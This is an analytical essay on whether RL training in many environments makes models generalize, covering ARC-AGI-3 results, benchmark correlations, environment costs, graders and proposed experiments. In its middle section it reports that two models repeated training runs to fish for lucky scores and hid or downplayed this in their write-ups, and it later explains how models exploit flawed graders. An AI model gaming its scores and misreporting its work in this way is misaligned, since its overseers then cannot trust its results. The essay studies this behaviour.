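The two setups use different harnesses for the same games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, for OpenAI's models, also preserves hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with similar features and said it beat Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had been discarding that model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to keep the comparison fair.

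GPT-6 Astra's scores in ARC Prize's tests depended heavily on the harness. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". Astra could clearly work out the rules, so its main difficulty in the standard setup was probably keeping track of what it had worked out.

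Earlier models may also have been better at the games than their official scores suggested. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed all the levels it attempted under the company's own harness, and compares this result with the official 30.2%. The company promotes the idea that harnesses matter, and a harness can also include tricks suited to the games its makers have studied. Still, official scores seem to have risen suddenly partly because models got better at organizing their own work. momom2 had predicted that the test would become fairly trivial once developers trained models to build a harness at the start of any task. That would be a very general habit, even if it sounds less impressive than learning to reason.

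### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize's action counts are directly relevant to Sutskever's claim that models generalize far worse than people. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

That is a strong result for Amodei's side. He defends the amount of training models need by arguing that a finished model can learn quickly within an episode, and these games measure how much experience a player needs when it has to discover the rules. Patel and Sutskever could fairly reply that counting actions leaves out everything the model does between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) gives the number of public games as 25, which leaves 110 others. If half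 of those were in the test, the run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed. The human players also had no scratch pad, whereas Astra kept detailed notes in a shorthand it invented for each game.

Still, thinking for a long time about a few observations is a reasonable way to learn from little experience. A company that wanted an agent to learn its expense system would care more about how many invoices the agent mishandled than about how much text it wrote to itself first. The amount of computation matters, but it is a different shortcoming from the one Sutskever described.

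### Whether the models practised similar games

The public games show developers the format, so a company could write a program to generate thousands of similar games with different rules and the same kind of screen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's earlier tests, explains that the foundation accepts record scores only on tasks it keeps hidden, which reduces the risk of overfitting and contamination. This makes it hard to train on the test games themselves, but developers can still train on similar ones.

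Statements from the developers and ARC Prize don't settle whether the models practiced on similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which may or may not have included such practice. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not proof of AGI. It can't tell from watching a model play where the model learned to play that way.

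Bedi's experiment shows how much prior knowledge could contribute to a score. An agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Using the manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4 that Bedi gives. A model that already has the rules doesn't need to be good at discovering them. Practice on similar games could give a model likely rules to try in a hidden game, though not the exact rules.

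However, the hidden games have their own rules, and three different developers reached scores above 97% within ten weeks. Among Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in late September, and Haiku 5.5, which came out nine days later, scored 2.8%. If practice games alone were enough for a high score, Anthropic could have used the same ones for Haiku. But it may have chosen not to, or Haiku may be too small to benefit, and ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness each model used. So this is only mild evidence against the simplest kind of coverage.

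If the sceptics are right and the models practised thousands of such games, the result would resemble DeepMind's AdA, which learned to discover hidden rules after practising in a vast family of similar worlds. The models would still have learned to learn, but only within a family of similar games. ARC Prize itself says that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, so success in them gives little indication of how quickly a model would learn what a new manager wants.

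Epoch AI's EBR-bench avoids part of the problem by measuring how much a model improves when it plays a commercial board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. Their pre-training may well have included the rulebook and players' advice, but that knowledge should help in the first game as well as the tenth, so it is harder to explain the improvement that way. Developers could have trained models specifically to use notes from earlier attempts, but this would be an example of what Amodei and Greenblatt propose. Results from one game can't show how widely the ability extends, but they suggest that models became better at learning from practice between one generation and the next.

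### Why scores on different tests rise together

If practice transfers, a model that improves at one kind of work should improve at others too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. A simple index of this sort gives each model $m$ a single capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, then predicts the score as

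$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

For instance, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1, a model rated 160 should score 50% and a model rated 174 about 80%. Such an index is useful only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

Models that do well on one test of unfamiliar tasks usually do well on others. ARC Prize lists scores for 19 models from July to November 2026 on both ARC-AGI-3 and the older ARC-AGI-2, in which the test taker infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order on both tests. The same foundation made both tests, so they are probably more closely related than, say, tests of coding and medicine.

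But scores can rise together without any transfer. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark depends only on how much its developer spent training for that benchmark, and that some developers simply spend more on everything. Write the spending as $E_m + \epsilon_{m,b}$, where $E_m$ is the developer's general level of spending and $\epsilon_{m,b}$ is an independent variation for each benchmark. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

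$$\frac{\text{Var}(E)}{\text{Var}(E)+\text{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

Even if practice for one test never helps with another, the correlation between benchmark scores is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 when the standard deviation of general spending is twice that of the variation between benchmarks. Something like this probably explains part of the observed correlation. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes popular benchmarks as reflecting the best training practices of their time, from chat to mathematics to long agentic jobs. Developers and test makers move on to the same new kinds of work at about the same time.

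Bigger models and better pre-training would also raise many scores at once, regardless of what the environments contributed. We can therefore learn more by comparing models that score the same on one test but differently on another.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides a good comparison. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a new version of its test with tasks from more repositories and more kinds of work, including security patches and making slow code faster. The reference solutions change 67% more files than before, and the graders demand more. All six models lost ground, but by very different amounts:

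| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of the old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |

A single general capability can explain most of this pattern. In the formula above, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon would widen as it did if the new test were about three times as steep, meaning it separated strong models from weaker ones more sharply. A test with longer tasks and stricter requirements could easily do that, since one serious mistake reduces a solution's score to zero. The pattern would also appear if the lower four had trained for the old test, as Sutskever's suspicion that developers choose environments with benchmarks in mind would predict.

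SWE-2, from Cognition's own line of coding models, ranked third on the old test and last on the new one, and no single capability number can produce both rankings. The differences are only a few points, so chance may explain the drop in rank, but it is also what we would expect if a specialized model had gained more from practice that resembled the old test.

The clearest mismatch involves two models that were practically tied at coding. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.6% and 47.5% on the older FrontierCode, but 61.4% and 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and 10.1% and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness might explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but it can't easily explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, where the model doesn't have to remember a long series of moves. Whatever brought Grok 4.7 to Gemini 4 Argon's level at coding did much less to improve its ability to infer unfamiliar rules.

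Gains within one family of models are uneven too. By OpenAI's figures, the score on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, rose from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Some of this much larger jump may come from how the harness handled GPT-5.6, and practice on games might explain some more. But a general skill can also improve with little effect on a test score until it crosses a threshold, after which the model can suddenly finish whole games.

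*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" when they reach expert level on hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. The scores here seem to combine a strong general component with a jagged one. The general component could come from broad transfer or from training on nearly everything that gets tested, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

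### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents help with its own research. The tasks are useful evidence because people needed the work done, whereas most benchmark tasks exist only to test models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

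This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if success depended only on how easy a task is to practise. Coding has more environments than any other kind of work, and a program can test and time serving code, whereas monitoring a training run requires noticing that something looks wrong. The simplest explanation is that monitoring is easier, because an agent can often do it by reading numbers and following a checklist, while serving code has to work within a huge private codebase on particular hardware.

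Patel would say that this private knowledge is what matters. A model can learn to program from a thousand public repositories, but it can't learn from them why OpenAI's engineers built their system the way they did. Amodei could answer that an agent should be able to find out by reading the code, and that agents are getting better at this. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by a factor of about 2.9 in the first group and 3.6 in the second, so the improvement extended to longer tasks.

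These are OpenAI's estimates, and researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over to the agents. OpenAI could also have trained its agents on its own past work, in which case the rise would partly reflect training on those kinds of tasks. Outsiders would need to know which tasks had training environments to tell whether this happened. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If a developer published the same ratings for its own agents and marked the tasks it had trained them on, outsiders could check whether the agents were also improving on the other tasks.

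### Asking models to invent a training method

Researchers can avoid the secrecy problem by testing a model on something that did not exist when it was trained. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, did this for Epoch AI using a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is related to the self-distillation that Patel hopes will let models learn on the job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the gains with SDPO's.

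Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method would sometimes get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking but can't tell how deliberate it was. If it is, the models carried a habit of chasing scores into a task they had probably never practised. Such transfer would be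 unwelcome to the optimists, though researchers who train models in varied environments had reason to expect it.

Patel and O'Neill think the test supports the view that practice on measurable research doesn't produce new ideas. The models had a clear goal, a score to improve and plenty of compute, yet they mostly recombined what they had learned. An optimist could fairly point out that Owen and Bye compared two models' attempts with one human method that had already succeeded, and that most researchers given a few weeks and the same equipment would also fail to match it. The test also covered only one problem, and models have improved since.

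The newer models' results complicate both interpretations. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably trained on text that included the SDPO paper, but neither fully solved the task. Astra scored highest with a partial, unacknowledged copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after some discouraging experiments. If a model falls short even when it knows the answer, part of the difficulty is in carrying out the research, and a lack of originality can't fully explain the earlier failure. Reading about a method is also apparently a poor substitute for practice in making one work.

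Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to build a grader for, deciding what the results mean and whether they answer the question.

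### From proofs to ordinary judgment

Mathematics gives the optimists their most impressive evidence. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

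Nobody had these solutions before, so no developer could have included them in training. This rules out the narrowest form of coverage, in which a model repeats an answer it has already seen. It also gives some reason to doubt that training can only make a model more reliable at things people already know how to do.

These proofs don't show transfer to a distant kind of work. Models have practised on enormous numbers of mathematics problems, and a proof checker is about as good as a grader can be. A sceptic can accept every one of the proofs and still compare the models to Sutskever's first student, who practised for 10,000 hours and became the best in the world at the contests she practised for.

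No program scores some parts of mathematics, such as choosing an approach or recognizing that a partial result is worth pursuing, and these parts are more interesting for this dispute. Pachocki expected long problems to teach this kind of judgment. The Riemann proof is mixed evidence for his view, since Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence, because a single prompt gave the model hardly any guidance. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code. In the rest, the model had to argue correctly without such code, and OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. That is a low failure rate for long arguments, although readers will need more than a day to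 find subtler mistakes.

A model that has learned to judge its own half-finished proofs may not be able to judge unfinished work in other fields. Greenblatt suspected in April that persistence carries over between fields much better than taste does, and the results outside mathematics mostly fit his view. From its experience with Devin, Cognition reports that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. These failures occur in programming, where models have had the most practice, but they concern things that a repository's tests usually don't check.

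Amodei says Anthropic sees substantial transfer to work that a program can't check, and Schulman has said much the same. Neither has published a comparison that would let others measure it. The nearest outside evidence is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

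Patel would not be surprised that the same generation of models could help prove the Riemann hypothesis but not do a research assistant's job to Epoch's satisfaction, since that job depends on local knowledge. Amodei's side can reply that models can transfer a great deal of what they learned and still fall short of a standard, and that a capable new employee might also disappoint on the first attempt at an unfamiliar organization's tasks. That reply depends on the models improving after feedback, as a new employee would. Results on EBR-bench suggest that the newest models can do something like this in a board game, where the rules stay fixed and every playthrough ends with a clear result.

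## Whether enough varied environments can be built

Even if practice in varied environments produces broad competence, developers still need to get the environments from somewhere. As Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, point out, reinforcement learning has no equivalent yet of the internet text used in pre-training, and people have to construct most of the tasks from scratch. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

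### What environments cost

A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Copies of complicated products cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of Slack. Several interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, though a few very complex programming tasks cost $20,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use.

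At these prices, the tasks can easily cost more than the software. If a spreadsheet clone costs $20,000 to build and has 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks account for $300,000 of the $320,000 total.

The largest developers can afford many environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. For comparison, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about quality. They said that experts aren't especially hard to find, but that someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't handing it to a language model. One founder said the only limit on his company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks that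 met customers' standards.

### Why a cheap task can be expensive

Mechanize's founders argued in August 2025 that developers should pay more for each task. The calculation by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, starts from the length of an attempt. Attempts at frontier tasks took about 100,000 tokens at the time, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, the public price of Grok 4's output, because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers. With 64 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek R1's training, one run costs

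$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task. Developers reuse tasks in later experiments and training runs, so Erdil and colleagues assume five uses, for a total of $2,400. With the 100,000-token attempts of 2025, the same five uses come to $480, which matches their advice to spend at least about $500 per task at that time.

Expensive tasks can be the better buy once compute is counted. Suppose half of all $200 tasks turn out to be useless, compared with 5% of $2,000 tasks, and the developer discovers this only after spending $2,400 per task on training compute. Each useful cheap task then costs ($200 + $2,400)/0.5 = $5,200, and each useful expensive one costs ($2,000 + $2,400)/0.95, or about $4,600.

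The conclusion reverses if compute is much cheaper. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for Beam used about 7.1 million processor-hours for more than 100 million rollouts, or at most about four minutes each. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, a rollout costs 36 cents, compared with $7.50 by Erdil and colleagues' figures. Five uses of a task would then cost about $115, so a useful cheap task would cost about $630 and a useful expensive one about $2,200. Beam is smaller than the leading closed models, and many of its tasks may have been short, so the estimate for frontier models may still hold. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends heavily on which model a developer is training. A developer can also use a few trial attempts to find and discard unsolvable tasks before paying for the other uses.

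Erdil and colleagues also expected spending on each task to rise in proportion to the compute used on it. Suppose the value of a task grows like $d^a c^b$, where $d$ is the money spent on building it and $c$ the money spent on compute. The best split of a budget is then

$$\frac{d}{c} = \frac{a}{b}$$

The ratio stays fixed as budgets grow, which supports the forecast of rising prices. But Erdil and colleagues give no estimate of $a$ or $b$, so the ratio could be 1 or 0.1. They also sell expensive environments. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and by early 2026 Barber and Denain's interviewees reported somewhat lower prices.

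### Spending and counts in late 2026

Spending on training data has grown quickly since those interviews. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document described in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake's revenue from AI training had reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies.

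All of these figures include work other than building environments, such as grading answers. But the suppliers are putting more money into environments. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million, partly to build more of them. Mercor had earlier bought Deeptune, whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the investor Zhan described frontier laboratories as "budgeting billions" for environments.

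If each of the million environments in Lambert's December estimate had a single task at the usual price, they would cost between $200 million and $2 billion in total, which a rich developer could conceivably afford. It seems more likely that most were generated automatically, because other counts are much smaller. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, and OpenAI's website copies and Deeptune's applications each number in the hundreds. These counts aren't strictly comparable, since a million containers might include only a few thousand distinct programs.

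### Four ways to generate environments

The simplest method, which Zeng and colleagues used for their 400 environments, is to write a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind. A Sudoku program, for example, can fill in a valid grid and then remove numbers, removing more to make the puzzle harder. Answers can be graded exactly and new puzzles take almost no effort to produce, but someone has to write a program for each kind of problem. The puzzles also differ only in their numbers and difficulty and all follow the same rules. Erdil and colleagues argue that this kind of generation gains quantity at the expense of diversity.

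Converting existing software produces more realistic tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public repositories. Its pipeline works as follows:

1. A filter keeps changes that programmers accepted, that come with a decent description of the problem, and that add or alter tests.
2. A language model reads the repository's files and writes instructions for installing the software.
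3. A program runs the tests before and after the original change. At least one must fail beforehand, every failing test must pass afterwards, and nothing that worked may break.

Only 21,336 tasks, or 4.7%, survived. At that rate, a million tasks would require about 21 million pull requests. Another system, SWE-smith, avoids this shortage by inserting bugs into working code. A language model may introduce a subtle error or undo an old fix, and a simple program may delete a loop or swap the two branches of a condition. SWE-smith keeps any bug that makes at least one existing test fail.

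Both methods vary the code a great deal, but the task is always to change code until tests pass, usually with similar tools. Kourabi and Patel believe that demand for fresh code is leading companies to buy defunct startups for their private repositories.

Software without tests takes more work to convert into an environment. The startup HUD makes tools that wrap a game, a browser or a spreadsheet program in a container and add a layer that turns the model's clicks and typing into actions. This makes the program easy to copy and reset, but someone still has to write the tasks and decide what counts as success.

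A language model can do that too, and can also invent the software. It might write an accounting program, fill it with invoices for an invented company, set a task and produce the grading criteria. The companies can differ in nearly every surface detail, but they all reflect the same model's assumptions about how companies work, so a thousand of them might all have an expense policy that employees follow. The software may also be poor. A researcher at a laboratory told Barber and Denain that many people have a model throw together a buggy copy of a website, and that this has produced a large number of useless environments.

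The most ambitious method is a learned world model, a network trained to predict what happens next in some setting. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun says a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). An agent could practise inside such a network without anyone programming the rules. The startup General Intuition has access to 2 billion video-game clips a year, and *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company turned down $500 million from OpenAI for this data.

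A world model can produce endless new scenes, but their behaviour comes from the recordings it was trained on. If the model has learned some physics wrongly, an agent can learn to exploit the mistake. The model also doesn't include a grader.

| Method | What varies | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Program with adjustable difficulty | Numbers, sizes, difficulty | Rules, form of the answer, grader |
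| Converted software | Programs, files, bugs | Tools, type of job, reliance on existing tests |
| Environment written by a language model | Screens, records, stories, stated rules | The model's assumptions and its blind spots in grading |
| Learned world model | Scenes and sequences of events | The range of the recordings, the network's systematic errors |

A developer could combine these methods, for instance by converting a program and then having a language model rearrange its rules. That would add real variety if the new rules changed what actions do. But each rearranged version would need a grader that still worked.

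### When the grader is wrong

Reward hacking limits how many environments a developer can use, because every new grader may have a flaw and making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of an environment's quality.

Hard tasks are especially vulnerable. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that succeed honestly and $h$ the share that succeed by exploiting a flaw. The exploit's share of all rewarded attempts is

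$$\frac{h}{h+q}$$

If a model happens to find an exploit in 1% of its attempts and solves the task as intended in half of them, the exploit accounts for about 2% of the rewards. If it solves the task as intended in only 2% of attempts, a rate that some builders accept, the exploit accounts for a third of the rewards. GRPO reinforces both kinds of success equally, so the exploit also becomes more common as training continues.

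Generating environments automatically makes exploitable graders harder to control. If 5% of a million generated graders had an exploitable flaw, a model would have 50,000 environments in which to practise cheating. Checking each grader for an hour would take one person about 500 working years. Language models can do much of the checking, but they may miss the same flaws as the similarly trained models that wrote the graders.

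Zhan thinks the problem is inherent in environments made by people, which he calls "gameable by construction", and prefers companies that take their rewards from physical experiments or robots. His claim seems too sweeping. People also make proof checkers, and flaws in those are far harder to find than flaws in a list of criteria for a slide presentation. Physical measurements can mislead too, if a model learns to produce a good reading without producing a good material.

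A grader that is hard to cheat can still measure too little. If tests don't check how well code is engineered, a model trained on enough of them may learn that poor code is good enough. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* discusses this problem.

Having experts judge every attempt would help but would be very expensive. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to assess a client presentation. Grading 64 attempts would take 16 hours and cost $1,600, more than three times the compute cost in Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the same run. Developers therefore pay experts to write criteria once, then have a language model apply them.

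*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, argues that ease of checking largely determines which tasks AI will master. Its conditions include a score that closely tracks the quality of the work and can rank many solutions from better to worse. As evidence, the essay notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But it also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about work that nobody has found a good way to score.

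### Grindability

In his June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as have results that can be checked. By "grindable" he means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always responds the same way to the same action and can be reset to the starting point. In programming, for example, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a repository.

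Patel's main example is computer use. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but progress had been slower than in programming. A developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Copying the site solves this, but has taken a lot of labour. He also mentions other possible causes, including how little good visual data models get in pre-training and how quickly video fills the context window, so the slow progress is only suggestive evidence for his explanation.

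Some work can't be copied at all. Besides the Senate race, which nobody can replay, Patel lists building a business, winning court cases and trading profitably. The results are often quite clear, but they may take years to arrive. Running attempts in parallel doesn't solve the problem, because sixty-four companies that started in the same market with the same plan would compete with each other, and each would change the conditions for the rest.

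Models that learn more efficiently need less repetition. GRPO compares many attempts at the same task, whereas a person who loses one court case might work out why and do better in the next. Patel therefore attributes the difficulty of grinding to models' poor sample efficiency. If models could learn a great deal from a single attempt, developers could use much more of the world for training without building a copy of it. Amodei's side can also answer that models could learn the necessary skills elsewhere, but that answer again depends on the skills transferring.

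### Robots have to put the dishes back

Physical environments for robots are harder to copy than software. A developer can make a thousand identical spreadsheets in seconds, but when a robot breaks a plate, someone has to clean up and fetch another. Robots also have to practise in real time. At one minute per attempt, Beam's 100 million rollouts would take a single robot about 190 years. A thousand robots working around the clock could finish in ten weeks, not counting the time needed to reset the kitchen between attempts.

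In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes robotics as "science rich and data poor". It has no equivalent of the web from which models can learn before they practise. Many laboratories train robots to imitate people and then have people correct the robots' mistakes, but Vedder thinks doing this for every new task would be untenable. He expects robots to follow the same path as language models, imitation first and then reinforcement learning, but says nobody has yet got the reinforcement learning to work properly.

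He is confident that the solution will be to reproduce real settings in a conventional physics simulator, train there, and return to the real world. A simulated kitchen can reset instantly and run in thousands of copies. But a small error in simulating how a wet plate slides may make a skill that worked perfectly in the simulation fail in the real world. Others hope to use learned world models. Shao (2026) reports in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* that these are already being used in robot training and control.

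Robots may still benefit from transfer. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without being trained for them. But its pre-training included people's first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely, so this is not an example of transfer from unrelated computer work, such as editing spreadsheets, to physical tasks.

### How much human work fits

To practise a job in the way current methods require, a model needs a simulation of it, a grader and a way to start again. These can fail separately:

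| Work | Can developers simulate it? | Can they grade it? | Can they repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | Yes | Yes, if they know the right totals | Yes |
| Making slides for a client | Yes | Partly, using criteria or expert judgment | Yes |
| Negotiating a contract | Only with a stand-in for the other side | Partly, since a good deal may damage the relationship | Yes, against the stand-in |
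| Washing dishes | Roughly | Yes | Slowly in a kitchen, quickly in simulation |
| Building a business | Only small parts of it | Eventually, by its profits | No |

Nobody knows what share of human work would pass all three tests. Foody writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. But its tasks come as written requests with supporting documents, and Kourabi and Patel consider them unusually digital and specific. Dividing a job into tasks also leaves out part of the work, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

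Part of what is missing is the local knowledge that Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes. Foody agrees that an agent will fail in real use without it, though his company, Mercor, profits if this is true because it sells companies tests based on their own work. Bespoke Labs takes a more general approach, building simulated firms with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Practice in many such firms might teach a model to look for local rules.

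Using AI to build environments should make simulation much cheaper, at least for software. Copying an application is the kind of large, easily checked programming project that models could already complete by 2026. Patel expects models' computer use to improve greatly once they can make accurate clones. Building the clones would also serve as replication training. Access to the original applications may then become the bottleneck. Amazon blocks most AI agents, and Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened limits on scraping products such as Gmail. Google can use its own software and knows in detail how people work with it.

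Cheaper clones help less with grading. A model can usefully grade work that it recognizes as good but can't yet produce reliably. This includes many tasks, since checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a model might notice that a legal brief ignores an important precedent long before it can write an excellent brief. But if it can't tell a good business strategy from a bad one, the environments it builds will reward some bad strategies, and simulating more companies won't fix that.

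## Tests that could tell transfer from coverage

No published experiment settles whether practice in many environments teaches a model to learn or only adds to the tasks it has covered. A developer that already owns thousands of environments could run one that does. The experiment would have to change only the variety of the training, which is hard because new environments usually come with more tasks, more compute and a better base model.

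### Changing only the variety

The developer would start with identical copies of a model that has finished mid-training. Each copy trains with the same compute on the same number of tasks, say 100,000, but the tasks come from 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 families of environments. The first copy therefore trains on 10,000 tasks per family and the last on only ten. Another copy gets none of this training and serves as the baseline, since mid-training may already have covered part of the test.

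A family here means a group of environments with the same rules, in the strict sense Zhang and colleagues propose. They count even InfiniteWeb, which generates whole websites, as a source of new tasks rather than new environments, because it only ensures that the paths its tasks need will work.

Ten families might happen to include some very useful ones, so the developer should repeat each run with different random selections. The families should be about equally hard at the start, since GRPO learns only from tasks with mixed results. Using more than one training budget would also help. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* found that an algorithm's rank when data is plentiful does not reliably predict its rank when data is scarce. Similarly, training on ten families could perform better in a short run but worse in a long one.

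After training ends, outsiders write perhaps 100 new families of environments that the developer has never had access to. Some should be close to ordinary training material, such as a rival spreadsheet program, and some far from it, such as running a simulated port. Before seeing any results, people from both sides of the dispute rank the new families by how far they are from the training families.

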